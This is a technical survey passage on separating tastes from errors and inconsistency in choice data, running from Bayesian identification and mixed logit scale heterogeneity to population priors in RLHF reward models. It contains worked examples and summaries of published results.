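The example depends on people repeating the same error every year. Two explanations are equivalent only if they make the same predictions about all the data the observer could collect, including repeated choices by one person. If choosing B were instead a slip that everyone had an independent 30% chance of making each year, then 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of people would switch plans from one year to the next. Under the taste explanation, nobody would. If the errors are slips, the chance that none of ten people switches is 0.4%, so observing ten people twice would nearly always distinguish the two explanations.

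The number of observations per person matters as well as the number of people. If each person makes only one choice, the observer cannot distinguish slips from lasting tastes, however large the sample. Many choices per person let the observer learn *H*, but the observer still cannot tell apart populations that share it.

Measuring each person in a second way doesn't always help. In an example from San Martín and González, every person has a hidden trait θ, which varies across people with a variance of 1. One measurement equals θ plus an error, and the other equals αθ plus an error. The four unknowns are α, the variances of the two errors, and the covariance between the errors. Data from a large population determine only three numbers, which are the variance of each measurement and the covariance between them. If both measurements have a variance of 2 and their covariance is 1, α could be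 1 with uncorrelated errors, or 0.5 with errors that have a covariance of 0.5. If θ is how much a person wants something, the observer can't tell whether the measurements agree only because both reflect the want or partly because their errors are correlated.

### When the odds do move

The 9 to 1 odds were between two fully specified populations. Modellers more often compare families of populations, in which case the data can shift the odds to a limited extent.

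Suppose that under the taste explanation, the share of people who want A is equally likely to be anywhere from 0% to 100%. Under the error explanation, everyone wants A, and the error rate is equally likely to be anywhere from 0% to 50%. The error explanation now predicts that between 50% and 100% of people choose A. That is half the range allowed by the taste explanation, so the probability density at a share of 70% is twice as high. If the odds start at 9 to 1 for taste, they fall to about 5.1 to 1 after ten people and 4.5 to 1 after 10,000, and they are still 4.5 to 1 after ten million.

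The observer has learned from the data the share who choose A, and she has used her prior to turn that share into an opinion about errors. If she had allowed error rates of up to 100%, the odds would have stayed at 9 to 1. Florens and Simoni describe the general case, in which data are informative about an unidentified parameter if the prior makes that parameter depend on an identified one.

Florens and Simoni also show that this dependence can be complete. In some models where differences between individuals follow a flexible (nonparametric) distribution, such as a Dirichlet process, a parameter of that distribution is a known function of something the data identify, so unlimited data reveal the parameter. This happens because the prior links each value of the parameter to different observable populations. For planners and rewards, a modeller would need reason to believe that populations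 that err and populations that don't almost never produce the same *H*. They add that in parametric models only a degenerate prior, which fixes the parameter in advance, gives this result, and they call it "completely artificial".

A comment in *discussion on identifiability and bayesian inference* (2022), a post on Andrew Gelman's statistics blog, argues that with proper priors "everything's a little bit identified" and with finite data nothing is completely identified, so statisticians should replace strict definitions with tools that measure how much the prior contributes. This is sensible, and easy to do in the health-plan example. Changing the prior odds from 9:1 to 1:1 lowers the probability of the taste explanation from 90% to 50%, whether the data cover ten people or 10,000. If the conclusion had come from the data, this probability would have changed much less than the prior did.

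### Reporting a range

Taste and error can also be mixed. Let *w* be the share of people who want A, *e*<sub>A</sub> the share of those people who choose B by mistake, and *e*<sub>B</sub> the share of people wanting B who choose A by mistake. The data fix one equation:

$$w(1-e_A) + (1-w)\,e_B = 0.7$$

San Martín and González encounter this equation in medicine, where a diagnostic test has unknown error rates and there is no better test to check it against. The data show how many people test positive, but not how many are ill.

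One equation can't determine three unknowns, but limits on the errors narrow the range of possible values for *w*. If fewer than half of each group err, *w* can be anything above 40%. If at most 10% of each group err, *w* lies between 67% and 78%. This range is called the identified set, and it contains every value that would remain possible even with unlimited data.

Moon and Schorfheide (2012), in *Bayesian and Frequentist Inference in Partially Identified Models*, find that in large samples a Bayesian credible set (the most probable values, with a chosen total probability such as 90%) leaves out part of the identified set. In the health-plan example, if every value of *w* and every error rate up to 10% are treated as equally likely beforehand, a 90% credible interval for *w* runs from about 68% to 76% even with unlimited data. The interval excludes 67% and 77% only because the prior makes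 them improbable, since the data don't count against either value. Moon and Schorfheide recommend publishing the identified set and a description of the prior within it alongside the credible set. Kline and Tamer (2016), in *Bayesian inference in a class of partially identified models*, go further and draw conclusions about the identified set itself, with no prior on the unidentified parameter.

A helper can trust a range for *w* only as much as it trusts the limit on errors used to derive it. Without such a limit, *w* can be anything from 0% to 100%.

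### One planner for everyone

The best objection is that the hyperprior shouldn't treat equivalent populations alike. A single planner that explains the behavior of a million people, each with their own simple reward function, seems a far better theory than a separate, idiosyncratic explanation for each person. On this view, a preference for simplicity may fail to separate reward from planning in one person but can help do so in a population.

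Armstrong and Mindermann prove their results for one agent. They do not extend these results to a population, but doing so takes only a short inference. They note that a state can encode an agent's whole history. It can also encode which agent is acting, so the whole population can be treated as one large policy.

Suppose a sensible human planner takes 10,000 bits to describe, and a sensible reward function takes 200 bits for each person. Explaining the behavior of 1,000 people with one shared planner then takes 10,000 + 1,000 × 200 = 210,000 bits. Writing out their 1,000 policies separately might take 10,200 bits each, or about 10 million bits in total, which is nearly 50 times as many.

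The greedy explanation can be shortened in the same way. Its program contains the sensible planner once and the 1,000 sensible rewards, runs the planner on each reward to get that person's policy, and turns the policy into its greedy reward, *R*<sub>π</sub>. The wrapping code appears only once, inside a loop over people, so if it takes 50 bits, the total is 210,050 bits. A simplicity prior can therefore favour the sensible explanation by at most about 50 bits, whether there is one person, 1,000 or a million.

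Requiring a shared planner doesn't exclude the greedy or anti-greedy explanation either, because each of those planners is the same for everyone. It does exclude the indifferent planner, which ignores rewards and so can't be shared by people who behave differently.

### Coding each reward separately

The objection is stronger if the prior does not let rewards share code, as in many models. These models choose one planner and then draw each person's reward independently from a fixed prior, so the length of an explanation is the length of the planner plus the length of every reward, counted separately.

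The sensible explanation still takes 210,000 bits. But each greedy reward must now include its own copy of the human planner, which makes it about 10,250 bits long, assuming that person's behaviour has no shorter description. For 1,000 people, the greedy rewards total more than 10 million bits. Population size therefore matters under this prior. The two explanations are nearly equal in length for one person, but for two people the one with the shared planner is already about 10,000 bits shorter.

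What makes the difference is an assumption that whatever people have in common belongs to the planner. This can go badly wrong, because people also have wants in common. Suppose that 150 of the 200 bits in each reward describe things that everyone wants, such as avoiding pain, and call this part *R*₀. The remaining 50 bits, *r*<sub>m</sub>, are personal. A modified planner can add *R*₀ to whatever reward it receives:

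$$p'(r_m) = p(R_0 + r_m)$$

The modified planner takes about 10,150 bits and the personal rewards take 1,000 × 50 = 50,000 bits, so the total is about 60,150 bits instead of 210,000. In the shortest explanation, avoiding pain is now a fixed habit of the planner, so a helper who maximises only *r*<sub>m</sub> will ignore pain.

A learned population prior is the natural fix. A model that learns the distribution of rewards can store *R*₀ there once, as part of what agents want. This also takes about 60,150 bits, so the habit and want explanations are now about equally simple. But if the population prior can be any program, it can also contain the human planner. It could draw a sensible reward, run the planner on it and output the matching greedy reward, which brings the greedy explanation back to within about 50 bits of the shared-planner explanation. This flexibility is the reason to learn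 a population prior, but it also removes the shared planner's advantage. A narrow family, such as Dirichlet distributions over a few state rewards, would keep the advantage, but the modeller has to choose that family.

None of this does much to rule out reversing every sign. The planner needs one minus sign, and if the prior on rewards is symmetric around zero, as a bell-shaped prior centred there is, each −*R*<sub>m</sub> is exactly as probable as *R*<sub>m</sub>. The description lengths of a population that wants what it seems to want and one that hates it and plans backwards then differ by only a few bits. Coding each person's reward separately can break this tie if negative rewards take longer to write. At one extra bit per person, 1,000 people would give the unreversed population a lead of 1,000 bits. But that lead depends on how the code writes numbers, and a code that makes negative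 rewards shorter would give the same lead to the reversed population. A learned population prior removes the lead in both cases because it needs only one minus sign for all the rewards.

### Weighting and excluding

A model can therefore get a definite answer from equivalent explanations in two ways. It can weight them, as with the 9 to 1 odds, or give all but one a probability of zero.

San Martín and González illustrate the difference with a parameter *a* when the data reveal only its absolute value. If unlimited data show that |*a*| = 3, a normal prior with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 makes 3 about 160,000 times as probable as −3. This is close to certainty, but *a* is still unidentified, because a prior centred on −2 would give the opposite answer from the same data. If the prior gives negative numbers a probability of zero, *a* is identified. San Martín and González call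 such exclusions "dogmatic constraints", and hold that a prior cannot identify a parameter merely by concentrating on some values.

Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf use a gamma prior in their softmax model. It excludes negative inverse temperatures, and with them the sign-reversed reading, and it weights the positive ones that fit equally well. They say that the form of their priors captures "our biases" about how tasks or experts are related, and they describe the hyperprior as something "which we select ourselves". They also chose a hyperprior that treats the distribution of rewards and the distribution of inverse temperatures as independent before any data arrive.

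Excluding an explanation can be reasonable. Few people would object to ruling out a population that plans backwards, and evidence supports some exclusions. But no later data can restore an explanation whose prior probability is zero, whereas giving it a nonzero probability keeps the doubt visible. The helper with 9 to 1 odds knows there is a 10% chance that all 3,000 B-choosers are mistaken, so she can ask a few of them what they think the clause says.

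A modeller who assumes that people never err estimates from the 10,000 choices that 70% of people want A, with a standard error of half a percentage point. A colleague who assumes that everyone wants A estimates from the same choices that 30% of people err, with the same standard error. Data from another 10,000 employees would make both of them more confident.

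## Separating tastes from inconsistency in choice data

Choice modellers estimate what people want from the routes, phones or medical tests they choose. Since at least 1999 they have disagreed about whether population data can separate differences in taste from differences in scale (α), their term for inverse temperature, or how consistently people choose. This is a simple form of the ambiguity between what agents want and how they plan, in which people's planners differ only in scale.

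### The mixed logit model

Suppose a traveller chooses between two routes, and the faster one saves 10 minutes but costs 5 kroner more. Let β<sub>time</sub> and β<sub>cost</sub> be how much each minute and each krone count against a route. The softmax rule gives

$$P(\text{fast}) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\big(-\alpha\,(10\,\beta_{\text{time}} - 5\,\beta_{\text{cost}})\big)}$$

With α = 1, β<sub>time</sub> = 0.2 and β<sub>cost</sub> = 0.3, she takes the fast route 62% of the time. Doubling α and halving both weights leaves this percentage unchanged, so we can estimate only the products θ = αβ from her choices. Hess and Rose (2012), in *Can Scale and Coefficient Heterogeneity Be Separated in Random Coefficients Models?*, point out that when modellers say they set α to 1, as they often do, they are estimating these products.

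The mixed logit model lets θ vary across people according to a distribution *f*. If person *n* makes *T* choices, and *i*<sub>nt</sub> is her choice on occasion *t*, the probability of the whole sequence is

$$P_n = \int \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(i_{nt} \mid \theta)\, f(\theta)\, d\theta$$

To compute the probability of a person's sequence of choices under a candidate *f*, the modeller draws many values of θ from *f*, calculates the probability of the choices given each value, and averages the results. The fitting procedure then adjusts *f* to make the whole sample's choices as probable as possible. This method is called empirical Bayes, and the fitted *f* is a population prior.

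### The case for a separate scale

The usual choice for *f* is a normal distribution. Jordan Louviere and several co-authors argued that much of the variation it captures isn't variation in taste. One early statement of this argument is Louviere and Eagle's *Confound it! That pesky little scale constant messes up our convenient assumptions* (2006). When Louviere's group estimated a separate model for each person, the distributions of weights were not close to normal, and one person's weights often looked like a scaled-up version of another's. Differences in consistency would produce this pattern, but so would differences in how much people care about the whole decision.

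Fiebig, Keane and colleagues (2010), in *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model*, with Louviere among them, combined the two sources of variation in one model:

$$\theta_n = \alpha_n\,\beta + \big[\gamma + (1-\gamma)\,\alpha_n\big]\,\eta_n$$

Here β is the average taste, η<sub>n</sub> is person *n*'s departure from it, and α<sub>n</sub> is her scale. The departures follow a normal distribution, and the scales follow a lognormal one (their logarithms are normal) with a mean of 1. γ, which lies between 0 and 1, sets how much α<sub>n</sub> multiplies η<sub>n</sub> as well as β. The model is a mixed logit with normal weights if α<sub>n</sub> is 1 for everyone. If η<sub>n</sub> is 0 for everyone, people share the same tastes and differ only in scale.

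Fiebig and colleagues compared the models on ten data sets, using a criterion that rewards fit and penalises extra parameters. A model with a separate scale beat the normal mixed logit on all ten. In the working paper behind the article (Fiebig, Keane and colleagues, 2007), one data set covered choices between mobile phones. On that data set, a model with 17 parameters, in which only the scale and an intercept varied across people, beat the mixed logit, which had 45.

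The data on pizza delivery suggest why. Of 328 people who each made 32 choices, about 7% always took the pizza with fresher ingredients and about 8% always took the cheaper one, while others chose almost at random. A normal distribution produces few people of either kind. A separate scale can produce both, because a very high scale makes choices nearly deterministic and a very low one makes them nearly random.

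Fiebig and colleagues also checked their criterion on simulated data from models with and without a separate scale, and it was right in 68 of 80 cases. But tastes were normally distributed in all 80, so the check shows only that the criterion can tell a normal distribution from a normal one multiplied by a lognormal one. It doesn't show how well the criterion works when everyone is equally consistent and tastes have a skewed distribution.

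In the working paper, Fiebig and colleagues acknowledge that differences in scale are observationally equivalent to one pattern of differences in taste, in which all of a person's weights rise or fall together. They call it a common misconception that the two kinds of model are fundamentally different. Their ten data sets are good evidence that the pattern exists, but not that inconsistency causes it.

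Fiebig and colleagues found that scale differences alone produced 40% to 66% of the total improvement in fit for medical tests and 71% for mobile phones, but only 13% to 23% for pizza and holidays. They tentatively suggest that people differ more in consistency when the options are complex. The same doubt applies here, because people may also differ more in how much they care about medical tests than about pizza.

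### Danish route choices

Hess and Rose accept that people may well differ in scale, but call attempts to separate these differences from taste misguided. They hold that the models with a separate scale fit better because they allow more flexible distributions of θ. To show this, Hess and Rose used 17,020 choices by 2,197 people in a Danish survey from 2004. Each choice was between two routes that differed in travel time and cost. They fitted five versions of the model, each with and without a separate lognormal scale. The table gives the log-likelihoods, where a number closer to zero means a better fit:

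| Time and cost weights | No separate scale | Separate scale | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same for everyone | −11,378.7 | −10,257.3 | 1,121.4 |
| Normal, uncorrelated | −9,663.6 | −9,367.5 | 296.1 |
| Normal, correlated | −9,654.0 | −9,347.3 | 306.7 |
| Lognormal, uncorrelated | −9,462.8 | −9,326.5 | 136.4 |
| Lognormal, correlated | −9,326.7 | −9,323.9 | 2.8 |

The first row proves little, because a separate scale is the only way that model can let people differ. In the normal rows, one extra parameter improves the log-likelihood by about 300, which earlier researchers would have taken as evidence of scale differences. But multiplying a normal distribution by a lognormal one also changes its shape, adding skew and heavier tails. The normal shape was already a poor one, since the estimates from the uncorrelated version imply that about 35% of travellers would rather spend longer on the road.

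Lognormal weights avoid both problems. They can't have the wrong sign, and the product of two lognormal variables is also lognormal, so multiplying the weights by a lognormal scale doesn't change the shape of their distribution. When the weights are also allowed to be correlated, a separate scale adds only 2.8, which Hess and Rose attribute to simulation error.

The table also contains two opposite explanations of the same choices. In the uncorrelated lognormal model with a separate scale, people's tastes for time and money are unrelated, and people differ greatly in consistency. In the correlated lognormal model without a separate scale, everyone is equally consistent, and the logarithms of the time and money weights have a correlation of about 0.75. The log-likelihoods of the two models differ by only 0.2.

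### The covariance example

A smaller example shows how this happens. Taking logarithms turns the product θ = αβ into a sum, log θ = log α + log β. If scale is independent of taste, then for two weights

$$\mathrm{Var}(\log\theta_k) = \mathrm{Var}(\log\alpha) + \mathrm{Var}(\log\beta_k)$$

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\log\theta_1,\log\theta_2) = \mathrm{Var}(\log\alpha) + \mathrm{Cov}(\log\beta_1,\log\beta_2)$$

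If everything is lognormal, the data determine the left-hand sides and nothing else about the spread. Suppose both variances are 0.5 and the covariance is 0.3. A modeller who assumes that tastes are independent concludes that log scale has a variance of 0.3. One who assumes that everyone has the same scale concludes that log tastes have a correlation of 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. There are many answers in between and one range beyond:

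| Variance of log scale | Variance of each log taste | Covariance of log tastes | Correlation of log tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.33 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | −0.1 | −1 |

Every variance of log scale from 0 to 0.4 fits equally well. A variance above 0.4 would require a correlation below −1. This limit assumes that scale is independent of taste, and without that assumption the variance has no upper limit.

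Data from more people would make the estimates of 0.5 and 0.3 more precise, but would not show which row of the table is correct. In the Danish data, the same calculation allows the variance of log scale to be anything from 0 to about 3.5. A variance of 0 means that everyone is equally consistent, while a variance of 3.5 means that someone one standard deviation above the median has a scale about 6.5 times the median. To narrow this range, Hess and Rose recommend using information from outside the choices, such as measured features of the respondents or extra survey questions.

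### Scale as one source of correlation

Hess and Train (2017), in *Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models*, treat scale as one of several reasons why people's weights on different attributes may be correlated. Their example is a programme that offers rebates and loans to people who buy efficient appliances. People who respond strongly to rebates may also respond strongly to good loan terms, which makes the two weights positively correlated. People who dislike borrowing may prefer rebates, which lowers the correlation, while scale differences raise it. If the estimated correlation is 0.3, nobody can tell how much of it comes from each source.

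A mixed logit with a full set of correlations already allows for all of these sources. With ten weights, it has 45 correlations, while the usual version of Fiebig and colleagues' model has one parameter to account for them all. Hess and Train therefore regard the "generalized" model as a restricted mixed logit. Its scale parameter captures whatever correlation it can, whether or not that correlation is related to consistency.

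With three or more weights, however, the restriction can be partly tested. In the lognormal case, if tastes are independent and only scale links the weights, every pair of log weights must have the same covariance. If the covariance is 0.3 for time and cost but 0.1 for time and comfort, tastes must be correlated, although scale may still vary. If all the covariances are 0.3, the link could be scale alone, or it could be that some people care more about travel in general.

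Hess and Train say that passing such a test shows only that the data do not rule out scale as the sole source of correlation. They add that the test may pass because there are too few data to detect other sources. When a modeller allows correlated normal tastes as well as a lognormal scale, only the assumed shapes of their distributions separate the two. The scale parameter then picks up whatever variation looks more lognormal than normal.

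Fiebig and colleagues also didn't scale the constants, the weights that represent a general liking for an option apart from its listed features. They had found that scaling these made the estimates unstable, and it seemed wrong to them because people may disagree about whether an intangible feature is good or bad. Hess and Train reply that a real difference in consistency affects every weight, so a factor that multiplies only some of them isn't scale, though it may still be useful.

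### Preference space and willingness-to-pay space

Modellers can also avoid separating scale from taste by estimating ratios directly. Dividing the time weight by the cost weight gives the value of time, the number of kroner a person would pay to save a minute. Because α multiplies both weights, it cancels:

$$\frac{\theta_{\text{time}}}{\theta_{\text{cost}}} = \frac{\alpha\,\beta_{\text{time}}}{\alpha\,\beta_{\text{cost}}} = \frac{\beta_{\text{time}}}{\beta_{\text{cost}}}$$

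Models that put distributions on such ratios and on the cost weight are said to be "in willingness-to-pay space", while those that put distributions on the weights themselves are "in preference space". Many applied papers treat the two as competing models and report that one fits better.

Hess (2026) argues in *Willingness-to-pay space and preference space* that both are ways of writing the same model. Two specifications are the same model if they imply the same joint distribution of weights across people. With lognormal weights and unrestricted correlations, the two versions match exactly. If lognormal versions differ in fit by more than simulation noise, either someone restricted the correlations or the fitting procedure stopped at a poor solution.

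The usual restriction is independence, which Hess says is not neutral because it has opposite implications in the two spaces. Independent weights in preference space imply that people who care more about cost have a lower value of time. If the value of time is independent of the cost weight instead, people who care more about cost must also care more about time.

If the two weights in the small example are for time and cost, neither assumption fits. The covariance of their logs is 0.3, but independence in preference space requires 0, and independence in willingness-to-pay space requires 0.5, the variance of the log cost weight. The variance of the log value of time is 0.5 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.4, but a modeller who wrongly set the covariance to 0 and kept the variances at 0.5 would get 1. Similarly, in the Danish data, the variance of the log value of time is about 2.4 in the correlated lognormal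 model and about 4.2 in the uncorrelated one.

### When the ambiguity is harmless

The true figure of 0.4 is the same in every row of the covariance table, whatever the scale. Anyone who only wants to know how people trade time against money can therefore ignore the dispute. For example, one of the two opposite explanations of the Danish choices implies that the median traveller would pay 26.2 kroner to save an hour, and the other implies 26.3.

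A helper choosing on behalf of one person can ignore it too, since rescaling all her weights doesn't change which route is best for her. Predicting her choices requires only θ.

But a modeller can still get the trade-offs wrong by assuming that people differ only in scale. Ambiguity between explanations that fit equally well doesn't affect the ratio between weights, but a restriction that fits badly can distort it. When Hess and Rose gave everyone the same tastes, the estimated value of time was 37.9 kroner an hour. When they kept tastes identical and let only scale vary, the estimate fell to about 8.7.

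It is also unclear whether the noise is error at all. In the pizza data, both the mixed logit and the generalized model predict that about 39% of people would choose gourmet pizza over traditional pizza at $4 extra. But only 23% of people in the mixed logit and 20% in the generalized model value gourmet pizza at $4 or more. Under either model, then, at least two in five of the buyers must be paying more than the pizza is worth to them.

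If the noise is error, a helper should talk these buyers out of the choices it led them to make. Hess and Train instead define the noise as the effect of factors that the researcher left out, and under that definition a buyer may have had a good reason for the choice. But left-out factors can't explain all of the noise if they stay the same, because, as Fiebig and colleagues point out, people in repeated experiments inevitably choose A over B and later choose B over an improved A. Such reversals don't show how much of the remaining noise is error.

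### When the ambiguity does harm

Comparing people, however, requires β itself. Davis, Burton and Kragt (2016), in *Discrete choice models*, warn about tests of whether two groups want the same things. A common procedure fits one set of tastes to both groups, lets the scale differ between them, and treats their tastes as shared if the fit is good enough. If the second group chooses completely at random, a scale of zero fits its choices whatever its tastes are, because zero multiplied by any tastes is zero. The procedure can therefore assign it the first group's tastes and attribute the randomness to inconsistency. This is a simple case of the indifferent planner, which fits any reward.

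Davis and colleagues simulated 5,000 data sets in which one group had definite tastes and the other chose at random. They found that an analyst could wrongly conclude that the groups had similar tastes if the model allowed their scales to differ. In the later journal version, *Scale Heterogeneity and Its Implications for Discrete Choice Analysis*, they add that the reported weights depend on arbitrary normalisation decisions, such as which group's scale to set to 1. Weights that look substantial for one group can be negligible after rescaling for the other.

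Adding up benefits across people causes the most trouble. Suppose a rich traveller would pay 200 kroner to save an hour and a poorer one would pay 100. Their choices give the following weights, which two readings explain equally well:

| | Rich traveller | Poorer traveller |
|---|---|---|
| θ from choices (per hour, per krone) | 1, 0.005 | 1, 0.01 |
| Reading 1: scale | 1 | 1 |
| Reading 1: tastes β | 1, 0.005 | 1, 0.01 |
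| Reading 2: scale | 0.5 | 1 |
| Reading 2: tastes β | 2, 0.01 | 1, 0.01 |

On the first reading, an hour matters equally to both travellers, and a krone matters half as much to the rich one. On the second, a krone matters equally to both, but an hour matters twice as much to the rich traveller, who also chooses less consistently. Hess notes that these two kinds of model are impossible to tell apart if scale can vary with income.

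If an hour is worth the same to both travellers, a transport authority that can save only one of them an hour has no reason to prefer either. If an hour is worth more to the rich traveller, the authority should choose the rich traveller. Measuring everything in kroner removes the scale but doesn't show which is true. An authority that adds up willingness to pay will choose the rich traveller in both cases, because it counts a krone as worth the same to everyone. That is a normative assumption that route choices can't test, however many are observed.

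## Population priors in reward models for language models

Developers of language models also collect choices from many people and have to combine them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a rater sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. The developer fits a reward model, a network that scores responses, to these comparisons, and then trains the language model to write responses that score highly.

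The usual reward model applies the softmax rule to two options, a special case known as the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

The left-hand side is the probability that a rater prefers response *A* to response *B* for prompt *x*. The fitting procedure makes the raters' choices as probable as possible, and the formula does not depend on who the rater was. Because each comparison is a one-step choice, the planner here is everything that determines how a rater's wants lead to her choice, including haste, false beliefs and biased judgment.

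### One reward for people who disagree

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects raters' choices but is not an input to the reward model. In the paper's example, a company with mostly high-income customers trains a chatbot to advise students on college admissions. Low-income students badly need to hear about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme, while the others would rather read something else.

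Suppose 20% of the students have low incomes, and hearing about the grant is worth 10 to them and −1 to everyone else. Mentioning the grant then has an average benefit of 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2. But the response that mentions it loses 80% of the comparisons, so the fitted reward for mentioning it is ln(0.2/0.8) ≈ −1.4 relative to leaving it out. RLHF then trains the chatbot to leave it out.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, when there are many possible responses, the fitted reward ranks them by Borda count, the average share of raters who prefer a response when it is paired with each of the others. A Borda count doesn't depend on how much anyone gains or loses. If the grant information were worth only 2 to low-income students, the average benefit would be −0.4, but the comparisons would be identical. They also prove that no algorithm can always recover the ranking by average benefit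 from anonymous comparisons, even with unlimited data.

### Modelling the spread without the individuals

Their own method, distributional preference learning, estimates a distribution of scores for each response. In one version the distribution is normal, with mean μ and standard deviation *s*, and the model maximises the probability of the observed choices under

$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2 + s_B^2}}\right)$$

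where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Everyone shares the same μ and *s* for each response, and the method infers nothing about any one person, so it offers no gain from a new user's comparisons.

A reward model that estimates a distribution of scores for each response can detect hidden context. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a public data set in which some raters had picked the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. The share of variation in scores that came from the responses themselves was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but 0.53 for the two combined, although the model never saw which instruction a rater had followed. The estimated distributions can also be used to score responses more cautiously. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer above the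 safe one 25% of the time. Scoring each response near the bottom of its estimated distribution cut this to 13% in the best version, while accuracy at judging helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%.

Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026), in *MixDPO*, let only the inverse temperature *c* vary, and call it preference strength. They build on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The reward *r* is implicit, and equals the logarithm of how much more likely the model is to write a response than a reference copy of it is. Their method, MixDPO, minimises

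$$-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\, \mathbb{E}_{c \sim p(c)}\;\sigma\big(c\,[\,r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\,]\big)\Big]$$

where *y*⁺ is the response the rater picked and *y*⁻ the one she rejected. This is a mixed logit in which only the scale is random. Training fits the language model and the distribution *p*(*c*), which is either lognormal or gamma, at the same time.

Imai and colleagues tested MixDPO on PRISM, a collection of conversations rated by over 1,500 people and designed to bring out differences in values. GPT-4-Turbo compared each trained model's responses with those of the same model before preference training. With a 2.8-billion-parameter model, ordinary DPO won 51% of comparisons, the lognormal version of MixDPO 60% and the gamma version 62%. On the more uniform helpfulness and harmlessness data, however, DPO won 69% and the gamma version 58%, and with a second model DPO won 72% and the gamma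 version 55%. These results are hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that modelling preference strength leaves aggregate performance unaffected. The paper did not test adaptation to a new user, because MixDPO has no parameters for individuals.

Because *c* is always positive, MixDPO assumes that everyone leans towards the same response. If half of the raters have a *c* of 1 and half a *c* of 3, a response that scores 1 higher wins 84% of the time, and no distribution of *c* can bring that rate below 50%. In the college example, MixDPO treats the low-income students who ask for grant information as having made a mistake. Imai and colleagues acknowledge that they model how strongly raters respond to a shared idea of quality and leave out disagreement about what quality is. MixDPO also draws a new *c* for every comparison, so it can't use one person's repeated choices to distinguish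 lasting differences from mistakes.

### Inferring a new user's reward

If a reward model can distinguish people by their preferences, a developer no longer has to average the preferences of the two groups of students. The chatbot can mention the grant to the students who want to hear about it.

Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, give each user a code *z*, much as PEMIRL does for each demonstration. An encoder *q* reads a user's comparisons *C* and returns a distribution over *z*, and the reward depends on *z*. Training maximises

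$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q(z \mid C)}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(y^+,z) - r(y^-,z)\big)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z \mid C)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

The first term favors codes that predict the user's choices. The second penalizes codes whose distribution is far from a prior *p*(*z*), which keeps the encoder from overfitting to a few answers. All users share the encoder and the reward network, and only the code differs from user to user. Drawing codes from *p*(*z*) and passing them through the reward network gives a population prior over reward functions.

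In the main test on language models, one simulated user always picked the more helpful of two responses and another always picked the more honest one. Poddar and colleagues dropped the comparisons on which the users agreed, so a single shared reward scored 50%, the best it could do. Given two to eight of a user's answers, variational preference learning scored 75%. With four simulated users the improvement was smaller, from 53% to 61%. In simulated robot tasks, choosing the questions that reveal most about *z* halved the number of answers the method needed.

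These are not gains on new kinds of user, because the same two or four users supplied the training data. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, point this out and test their own method on people it has never seen. Their reward for person *h* is a weighted sum:

$$r_h(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{d} w_{h,k}\,\phi_k(x,y)$$

A language model outputs the features φ, which are the same for everyone, while each person has their own weights *w*<sub>h</sub>. Training fits the features and all the raters' weights together by maximising the Bradley–Terry probability of the raters' choices. Fitting a new person's weights with the features fixed is then ordinary logistic regression. The population therefore determines which features are available, but the basic objective has no distribution over weights that would pull a new person's weights towards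 the average.

Barreto and colleagues simulated users who like or dislike each of 13 properties of a response, such as its length or its number of adverbs, giving 8,192 possible users. The model never saw these properties, so it had to learn its own features. Given 10 comparisons from each of 500 new users, it correctly predicted about 70% of their other choices. Two language models from 2024, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, did no better than chance with the same 10 comparisons in their prompts. Refitting only the last layer of an ordinary reward model didn't help either, so the benefit came from distinguishing between raters during training.

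They also derive a bound on how far the error measured on the training data can be from the error on the whole population. With *m* raters and *n* comparisons from each, its main term grows with the square root of

$$\frac{1}{m}\left(\frac{V_{\text{within}}}{n} + V_{\text{between}}\right)$$

where the two variances describe how much the model's loss varies within one rater's comparisons and between raters. Suppose they are 0.2 and 0.05, and the budget is 1,000 comparisons. Asking 10 raters for 100 comparisons each makes the main term about 4.6 times as large as asking 1,000 raters for one each. Barreto and colleagues accordingly suggest recruiting as many raters as possible, though they add that this may not be feasible. For an observer who wants to separate slips from tastes, one comparison per person is the worst possible design.

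### Real raters

Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, provide a test on real people. Their method, Meta Reward Modeling, also uses a weighted sum of shared base rewards, only two of them in the main experiments. It learns the starting weights *w*₀ in the same way that MandRIL learns the starting point of a reward network:

$$w_i = w_0 - \alpha\,\nabla L_i^{\text{few}}(w_0), \qquad \min_{w_0,\,\phi}\; \sum_i a_i\, L_i^{\text{held}}(w_i)$$

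*L* is the Bradley–Terry loss, and the outer update trains both the base rewards φ and the starting weights. The factor *a*<sub>i</sub> gives more influence to users whose preferences the adapted model still predicts poorly.

Cai and colleagues trained on half the users in each data set and tested on the other half. Each new PRISM user supplied about three conversations for adaptation, and each new rater of Reddit summaries supplied 50 comparisons. The table gives the percentage of new users' remaining choices that each method predicted correctly. The two Reddit columns differ in how many comparisons each training user supplied.

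| Method | PRISM | Reddit, 100 per training user | Reddit, 150 per training user |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reward for everyone | 64.2 | 67.8 | 68.2 |
| Variational preference learning | 64.0 | 67.7 | 67.9 |
| LoRe | 63.1 | 68.6 | 68.8 |
| Meta Reward Modeling | 64.9 | 69.0 | 69.5 |
| Meta Reward Modeling, newer embeddings | 65.2 | 69.6 | 69.8 |

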